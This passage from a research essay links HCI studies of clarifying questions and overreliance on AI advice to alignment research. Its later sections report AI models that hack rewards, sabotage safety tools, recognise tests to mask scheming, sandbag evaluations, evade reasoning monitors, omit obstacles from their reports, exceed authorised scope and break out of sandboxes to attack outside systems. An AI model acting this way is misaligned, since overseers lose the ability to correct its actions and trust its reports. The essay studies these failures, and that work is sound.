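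The 74% is probably more than most real users would gain. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a person, and that their summaries left out more technical detail than naturally vague issues usually do. The simulated user also had all the information from the start, so the experiment measures the benefit of retrieving what the user already knows and provides little evidence about preferences that form only during the work.

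### Training models to ask

A model trained on single-turn preferences may learn that questions are bad answers. Suppose the 100 travellers are now raters, and each compares two responses to the same request: the cheapest flight, or a question about whether price or journey time matters more. The 60 who wanted the cheapest flight prefer the response that gives it to them, and the other 40 prefer the question. The reward model learns that the guess usually wins, and training pushes the model towards guessing. If the raters had judged the conversation one turn later, the question would have led all 100 to the right flight at the cost of a short reply. (The numbers are invented, and real raters may well be more patient.)

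Chen and colleagues argue that a request for clarification may improve the whole workflow even if people like it less in the moment. Their proposed objective would train a model to maximise $\mathbb{E}[r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T]$, the average total reward over an interaction of $T$ steps, instead of the reward for a single response. A question that scores badly at step 1 can still belong to the best sequence if it raises the rewards at later steps. This objective is an untested research goal. One practical difficulty is supplying the person's replies during training. Real people are slow and expensive, and a model trained on simulated users may learn to ask the questions that simulated users answer well.

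Researchers have started to work on training of this kind. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train models to ask better clarifying questions about software tasks, to reduce the burden on users. Others change the software around the model and leave its weights unchanged. In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) built a system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that separates detecting missing information from writing code. It solved 69.40% of the tasks on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.20% for a standard single agent. It also asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. In the crossed experiment, this system would count as a change to the interface, even though the screen design stayed the same.

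The problem has not disappeared with newer models. *CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and two other models, reports that methods which leave the model to decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Its own method first searches broadly for possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it achieved the best F1 score of the methods compared, for all four agents. (F1 combines the share of necessary questions that the agent asked with the share of its questions that were necessary.)

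### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asked about everything would be useless. François and colleagues note that approval steps, such as a check on spending above a set amount, help prevent serious errors but can also interrupt the user's work. A short calculation shows how to weigh the two. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of a question, with both costs in minutes of the user's time. Guessing costs $pL$ on average. Asking costs $c$, if the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

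$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a question takes 2 minutes of the user's time and sorting out a charge to the wrong card takes 60, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 30. If getting the wrong seat bothers the user only as much as losing 4 minutes, the agent should ask only when its guess is more likely wrong than right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent score how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and ask once the score reaches a threshold. By this calculation, using the same threshold for every decision would produce too many questions about seats or too few about payments.

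The agent also has to notice that something is missing. Suppose that 20 of every 100 requests are incomplete and that each interruption takes 2 minutes. Going ahead with an incomplete request wastes an average of 5 minutes on a minor task and 30 on a serious one. These figures are invented, but the error rates for the two Claude models come from Vijayvargiya and colleagues.

| Minutes lost per 100 requests | Minor tasks | Serious tasks |
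|---|---|---|
| Never asks (like Qwen 3 Coder) | 100 | 600 |
| Always asks | 200 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong encouragement | 56 | 146 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate encouragement | 84 | 129 |

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, fails to ask on 18% of the 20 incomplete requests (3.6 of them), which loses 108 minutes if the tasks are serious. It asks on the other 16.4, and unnecessarily on 3% of the 80 complete requests (2.4 of them). These 18.8 interruptions take about 38 minutes, so the total time lost is about 146 minutes.

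Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished complete issues from incomplete ones more accurately than Claude Sonnet 3.5 (89% against 84%), and it wastes less time on minor tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 does better on serious tasks because it misses only 9% of the incomplete requests, although it asks unnecessarily on 24% of the complete ones. It becomes the better choice when failing to ask a needed question wastes more than about 21 minutes, so choosing on accuracy alone would give the wrong model for serious tasks. The calculation assumes that an answer repairs the request completely, which is too generous, since even the best model in the experiment did not recover all of its performance by asking.

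The calculation also fails where the decision isn't the agent's to make. If the agent is 99% sure that the user would accept a charge to the personal card, guessing loses only 0.6 minutes on average and asking takes 2, so by the calculation it should go ahead, even though the user never gave it that choice. Authority works better as a rule applied before the calculation, so that the agent asks, however confident it is, unless the user has already granted permission. Users can grant it in advance, as when one of Long and Chilton's imagined travellers lets the agent book any flight under 400 dollars without asking. If an agent then ignores a limit that the user stated clearly, the request wasn't at fault, and asking more questions won't solve the problem.

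The division of work follows from what each side can measure or change. HCI researchers can find out which gaps matter to people, which decisions they want to make themselves, and what $c$ and $L$ really are. A simulated user can't supply these values, because it loses nothing when an agent interrupts it. A question may take a person ten seconds to answer if they are watching the screen, but delay the task by three hours if they have gone to lunch. Model researchers can then train the agent to recognise an incomplete request and to ask when the expected loss justifies it. Without the user studies, they will probably have to guess how many unnecessary questions to accept to avoid one missed question.

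## Users who rely on AI when it is wrong

An agent that asks all the right questions can still give a wrong answer, and the user then has to notice the error. Users' reported trust in the system doesn't measure how often they miss such errors, and neither does the number of questions they answer correctly with its help.

Most researchers study this with a two-step experiment. Participants answer a question alone, then see advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong and give a final answer. The researchers count how often participants accept wrong advice (overreliance) and reject correct advice (underreliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of this subject, 20 of which used this two-step procedure.

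Suppose three groups each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fare is refundable. The AI is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

| Invented results | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | All advice accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Group B | 5 | 15 | 70% | 80% |
| Group C | 14 | 24 | 70% | 62% |

Groups A and B were equally accurate, but A accepted all the wrong advice and B accepted only a quarter of it. Groups B and C accepted the same amount of advice and might well report the same average trust. But C accepted 70% of both the right and the wrong advice, so its members could not tell right advice from wrong.

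The first answer shows what the advice changed. If group A's members would have got 12 of the 20 questions right alone, the wrong advice turned 12 correct answers into wrong ones, and on the other 8 it only confirmed a mistake. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures based on this idea: how often people who start out right keep their answer against wrong advice, and how often people who start out wrong switch when the advice is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that researchers can use the first answers to work out how well the best possible combination of person and AI would have done.

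Experiments that ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may understate overreliance among people who only read the advice. Answering first makes people think before they see the AI's answer, and some designers require it to reduce overreliance.

### Explanations and sources

Researchers in explainable AI build methods that show why a model produced an output, partly in the hope that users will spot the bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in nearly all earlier studies where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often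 looks like an improvement.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the model.

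On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI gave its confidence without explanations, and 88% with explanations. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, these explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes unaided. The researchers also tried showing the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

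Today's chatbots usually write their own explanations, which justify an answer but may not describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

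| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Agreement when Theta was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| With sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| With both | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources, which were links to other websites, increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had clicked and 24.2% if they had not, although people who click may be more careful anyway. The sources were all real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links that chatbots provide.

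Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident in three of the twelve questions, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

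Showing sources without explanations can lower overall accuracy when the AI is much more accurate than its users, as Kim and colleagues point out, so the table doesn't establish that designers should leave explanations out. Suppose Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment. For every 100 answers, adding an explanation to the sources would lead people to accept about 0.9 more wrong answers and reject about 5.9 fewer right ones. The explanation would be worth including unless accepting a wrong answer did nearly seven times as much damage as rejecting a right one, which is probably not true of a restaurant recommendation but might be true of a drug dose.

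### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer.

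When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people accepted its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, and 48% of the time on average with the three interventions. With the interventions, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time, up from 8%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals. The interventions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

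Across all meals, accuracy in finding the ingredient was about the same with immediate advice (56%) as with an intervention (57%). These averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right, so people seem to have become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

The participants who trusted the AI more, and those who were more eager to use it again, did worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses its interface by user ratings could easily pick one that leads users to accept more of the AI's errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes the same problem in other studies, where encouraging deliberation reduced overreliance but people liked the system less.

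The type of prompt matters too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several types on people reviewing plans and drafts written by an AI. People asked about the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those given "what if" prompts missed the most. Only these two types differed significantly from each other.

### Showing uncertainty

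The wording of an answer can strongly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". This would be very useful if the confidence expressed in an answer matched how likely it was to be correct.

More detailed signals of an AI's uncertainty don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with AI answers, four of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the uncertain words. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because the unshaded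 words looked as if somebody had checked them. The scores for each step led people to do fewer web searches and check fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The researchers wanted to reflect what models produce in practice, and models are often overconfident when wrong, so they did not select answers by the quality of their uncertainty scores. The experiment is therefore realistic, but it can't show whether the displays or the scores were bad.

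### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

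One set of experiments in their analysis suggests why. The AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

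The overall result has not changed with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also included the AI working alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models studied are probably out of date.

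In the newer studies, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations help people spot errors, because if the AI is usually better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will improve their results, as in the fake-review studies. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of the task. These comparisons are exploratory, and the studies differed in many other ways.

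### The lesson of explainable AI

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) presents explainable AI as a warning to researchers in AI safety and ethics. Explainable AI researchers built technical methods on the assumption that more transparent models would help people work with AI. Studies with human participants then found that explanations could increase overreliance and make decisions worse.

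Researchers could evaluate those methods without testing the assumption, for example by checking whether people could predict a model's output from its explanation. Bansal and colleagues warn that such substitute tests can give misleading conclusions about how well people decide with the AI's help. They also cite research in which explanations misled even data scientists into trusting models too much before deployment.

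Anyone funding model research should therefore ask whether its benefit depends on what people do with the result. If a project trains agents to explain their reasoning more clearly so that users will catch bad actions, someone should plant bad actions and count how many of them users catch, preferably before the project spends most of its money. The benefit of training an agent to take fewer bad actions doesn't depend on users catching them.

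Explanations can still be useful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which they reduced overreliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the task alone. Theta's population figures met that condition, because comparing two numbers is much easier than looking up where South Americans live. Researchers identified the condition through user studies, but producing explanations that meet it is mostly a job for model researchers.

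### Rare errors, long use and lost skill

Thinking prompts take time, and they prevent fewer accepted errors when the AI is rarely wrong. In the meal experiment, reducing acceptance of wrong advice from 64% to 48% prevented 4 accepted errors per 100 answers, because a quarter of the advice was wrong. A 30-second wait for every answer would add 50 minutes per 100 answers, or about 12 minutes for each error prevented. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time and the wait worked equally well, preventing one error would take more than five hours of waiting. People would probably also check less carefully if they rarely found an error. A designer could reserve the wait for payments and other serious steps, but it would then not prevent errors elsewhere.

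Convincing errors are a separate problem. The contradictions in Theta's answers reduced overreliance, but a better model might write consistent explanations and still sometimes be wrong. Users would then encounter fewer errors but probably miss a larger share of them.

The experiments also provide little evidence about long-term use. Those by Bansal, Buçinca and Kim and their colleagues each took about 15 minutes, so none of them shows whether people start to ignore a prompt after a month. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. They also found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed recruited novices, often for tasks outside their expertise. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that earlier research mostly used multiple-choice questions, and answering those is quite unlike supervising an agent that books travel.

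Long use could make overreliance worse if people lose the skills they need to check the AI's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a theory in which users move from distrust to sensible use and then to dependence, until they leave even the checking to the AI. It also describes a study of 77 people whose AI assistant contained planted misinformation. The heavily reliant users copied whole paragraphs, skipped the initial reading, and accepted false claims even when they hesitated. Such habits give people little practice at checking, but the study does not show that anyone's skill declined.

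Bo and colleagues include skill erosion among the recognised harms of AI, but the evidence is thin. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research on knowledge work in which people who had fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. Failing to learn something new may be different from losing an established skill. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Researchers could study this by testing how well people work without AI before and after several months of using it, and comparing them with people who had not used it.

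If skills do fade, the bird and hotel results suggest what might happen. Someone who can identify 81% of birds improves on an AI that is right 73% of the time. If that person's own accuracy fell to 55%, they might make the AI's results worse, as people did with the hotel reviews. (The tasks differ, so this is only a guess.)

### What model research has to supply

An interface can only display the confidence that the model provides. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also describes models such as GPT-4 as overconfident. Newer models may be better calibrated, but designers should check a model's confidence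 before displaying it. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their review classifier's confidence scores before showing them, so even their simplest interface needed work on the model's output.

A model can be well calibrated without helping users find its errors. For example, two models might each get 90 of 100 answers right. The first gives every answer 90% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. The second is equally well calibrated, but it gives 95% confidence to 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 70% to the other 20, of which 14 are right. A user with time to check 20 answers would find about 2 errors with the first model, and 6 with the second by checking the answers given 70% confidence.

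Model researchers can also make errors easier to notice, for example by training models to cite a source that supports the claim or to give the figures behind a conclusion. Training on immediate user preferences may not encourage either. Chen and colleagues point out that users can take fluency as evidence of correctness, and that they may dislike expressions of uncertainty and clarifying questions at the time.

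*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a training method that addresses both errors in reliance experiments. A simulated listener accepts or rejects the model's answers. Training rewards the model when the listener accepts a right answer and penalises it when the listener accepts a wrong one or rejects a right one. The method presumably works better for real users the more closely the listener resembles them, and HCI experiments can measure that resemblance. For example, if the simulated listener read every source, a model could earn full rewards by leaving the evidence of its mistakes in the links, where 189 of Kim's 308 participants never looked.

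## Misgeneralised goals and deception

A user who checks every source still judges a model only by its output. If two different goals would have led to the same behaviour in every situation so far, checking more output won't show which one the model learnt. The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from a video game.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment behind the coin example in the discussion of Gilbert's argument. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent can't rely on memorised routes. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

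For the test, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, apparently because it had learnt to move right.

A success rate can hide a misgeneralised goal. *CoinRun* (2023), which promotes its own remedy, reports that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Even an agent that ignores coins will run into some of them by accident, and the 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

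Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what an observer can infer about an agent's goal. Let $\tau$ be a record of its behaviour, $R_1$ the goal of getting the coin and $R_2$ the goal of moving right. The odds between the two goals are then

$$\frac{\eta(R_1\mid\tau)}{\eta(R_2\mid\tau)}=\frac{p(\tau\mid R_1)}{p(\tau\mid R_2)}\times\frac{\eta(R_1)}{\eta(R_2)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before anyone watched the agent, and the fraction before it compares how well each goal predicts what the agent did. In the training levels, both goals predict that the agent will run to the right, so the comparison fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, even after ten thousand levels. With the coin in the middle, a coin-seeking agent might miss it 5% of the time and a right-moving agent 45% (invented figures). Each miss would then multiply the odds in favour of "move right" by nine.

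Watching the booking agent while the company account works is no more informative than watching the training levels, whatever the interface shows. But Langosco and colleagues also discovered the fault from behaviour alone. Unlike a user, they could decide where to put the coin and retrain the agent. They also ran further experiments to check whether the agent was heading for the wall, and the results favoured "move right".

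Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. If an agent that ignores coins misses about 45% of them, as the 2023 baseline suggests, fewer than 1% of the training levels penalised the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

Other cases were harder to fix by varying the training data. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese across a larger region, the agent kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. Nobody can say in advance how much variety is enough, and developers also have to guess which feature to vary. For the booking agent, that feature was whether the payment account worked, which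 is easier to identify after the complaint than before it.

In another maze, the agent learnt to go to a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on if the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and researchers can't determine this by inspecting the agent.

### Cheating that spreads

Language models can learn similar shortcuts through reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task by cheating. The training mistake differs from the one in CoinRun because the wrong behaviour itself earns the reward, but in both cases the model carries what it learnt into new situations.

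In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that learnt to cheat in real coding environments used in Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the obvious remedy, telling the model during training not to cheat, gave the worst results, while models that were encouraged to hack misbehaved least. The proposed explanation is that a model which regards cheating as allowed doesn't associate it with lying and sabotage. Few people would have found this technique without experimenting on models, and Anthropic says it now uses it when training Claude.

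Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. They consider the resulting model, which they call Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what a real training run might produce if the company made no serious effort to prevent cheating. In simulations of recent security incidents, Hacker-Opus broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Because both versions faced the same situations, the difference is fairly strong evidence that the training caused the attacks.

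Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or offered no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave immorally in general. Someone who only chatted with Hacker-Opus would probably have seen no misbehaviour, and Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from standard behavioural tests that the model was misaligned.

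### Training against deception

The best-known attempt to train a model not to deceive dates from September 2025, when OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals). The two had found that models from several companies took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. OpenAI then trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. Covert actions fell from around 13% to 0.4% in o3, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, according to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*.

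The difficulty is that the models often recognised that they were in a test, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced the scheming. Let $q$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $a$ its rate of covert action in those tests, and $b$ its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The measured rate is

$$m = qa + (1-q)b$$

Suppose that $a$ is zero and $b$ is 13%. Training that only taught the model to recognise 97% of its tests would produce a measured rate of $0.03 \times 13\%$, or about 0.4%, and the model would behave as badly as before outside tests. This is an extreme case, and nothing in either account suggests that the whole improvement came about this way, but the fall from 13% to 0.4% doesn't rule it out. eWeek quotes a remark that the two outcomes "look the same from the outside".

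Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that models may be improving at recognising tests faster than researchers are improving at testing. OpenAI similarly cautions in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Investigators can also search a model for an objective that they have not been told. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of a reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated it, and three identified the objective, according to an account from United Nations University. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that later uncovered the hidden goal in the same challenge. In *Open Source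 Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model so that others could test their methods on it.

Auditors did much worse in a harder exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which one team trained five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they concealed their abilities in some evaluations. The other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It classified only one model correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would have got two or three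 right on average.

The first team was trying to defeat the auditors, so accidental failures may be easier to find. Five models are also far too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, the auditors were specialists with much more time and access than any user has.

In the exercise, training on a single correct answer also restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could therefore train all five models this way and remove the sandbagging without learning which two had it. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for the short term, but warn that sandbagging that arises in other ways may be harder to undo.

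### Automated researchers

Repairing models may soon take researchers much less work, at least for failures they can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks.

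The score for benchmark $b$ is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is $(c_1c_2c_3)^{1/3}$. A method that gets 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 60%, but its geometric mean is zero, so a method has to work on all three benchmarks. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

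For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures they addressed. Those researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after a test, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs in which their monitoring detected cheating, such as secretly using benchmark data.

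They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about 4 dollars an hour in model use, compared with the 150 dollars an hour they paid their human researchers. If costs are similar elsewhere, deciding what to measure will become a larger part of the work.

Their deception benchmarks, for instance, penalise a model for lying under pressure. The message "Your flight is booked. All set." contains no false statement, so a training method could get a perfect score on such benchmarks and still leave the booking agent free to omit any mention of the personal card. Researchers would have to study travellers to find out which omissions mislead them. Benchmarks also don't cover goals that nobody has noticed yet.

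### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The traveller had the same two complaints about the flight booking.

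OpenAI planned to investigate the root cause and then fix the model itself with reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This plan is consistent with OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which calls model alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection.

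Somebody has to decide what the correct behaviour is before it can be rewarded. In a statement in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A booking agent that gives up whenever a payment fails never exceeds its authority, but it isn't very useful. Deciding when an agent should keep trying and when it should stop requires the same studies of users as deciding how it should handle unclear requests.

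OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was evidently still a problem after GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Because it also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, its similar scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour than GPT-6 Astra's.

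### Do these findings apply to ordinary use?

It is reasonable to doubt that all this matters for booking flights. Researchers deliberately trained the models in the audits to misbehave, and chose Hacker-Opus's training environments for being hackable. Anthropic (2026) describes its simulation results as what its researchers discover when they actively look for misalignment under controlled conditions. A model might also treat an obvious simulation as a game. ITPro points out that the incidents involving OpenAI's agents came largely from internal evaluations, not from customers. Most travellers don't grade their booking agent, and even Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when it had no grader to satisfy.

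The sceptics are right that failure rates in the laboratory don't carry over to ordinary use. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises, with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, and the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs. That doesn't mean 29.2% of flight bookings would go wrong. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI accepted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the model, but replied that the model had still failed to follow its instructions. In some tests it continued even after an explicit statement that anything not listed was out of scope.

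A better reply comes from four accidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet. So behaviour that one could dismiss as play-acting in a simulation caused real breaches. The assessment also gives the sceptics some support, because Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other sources and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

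Some ordinary work also resembles a graded task. When a developer asks a coding agent to make failing tests pass, the tests are a visible grader, and an agent that had learnt to satisfy graders might well tamper with the tests. The laboratory studies show which failures are possible and what kind of training can cause them, but researchers need evidence from ordinary use to learn how common they are there.

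### What users can report

Users can provide some of that evidence, which is one reason to think HCI can contribute here. Suppose a booking agent charges the wrong card once in every 10,000 bookings. A test of 400 bookings has about a 4% chance of including at least one such error. A million real bookings would include about 100, and if one affected user in 20 complained, the company would receive about five reports. These reports would also describe situations in which the model's inputs gave no sign of a test, so they bear on $b$, the rate that tests may underestimate.

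Outsiders sometimes notice an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic missed one of its four incidents in its first search and found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

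User reports are least useful against deception, because people can't complain about what they haven't noticed. If the agent's message hides the charge and only one affected user in 200 complains, the company can expect one report per two million bookings. An interface designer could make these charges easier to notice by adding a monthly list of the cards the agent has charged, generated from payment records without the model's involvement.

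Some failures also go unreported because the people who might report them never encounter them. For a blind audit, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. The models did this when Anthropic's own staff used them but generally not otherwise, so outside users would have seen almost none of it.

### Tools that auditors can use

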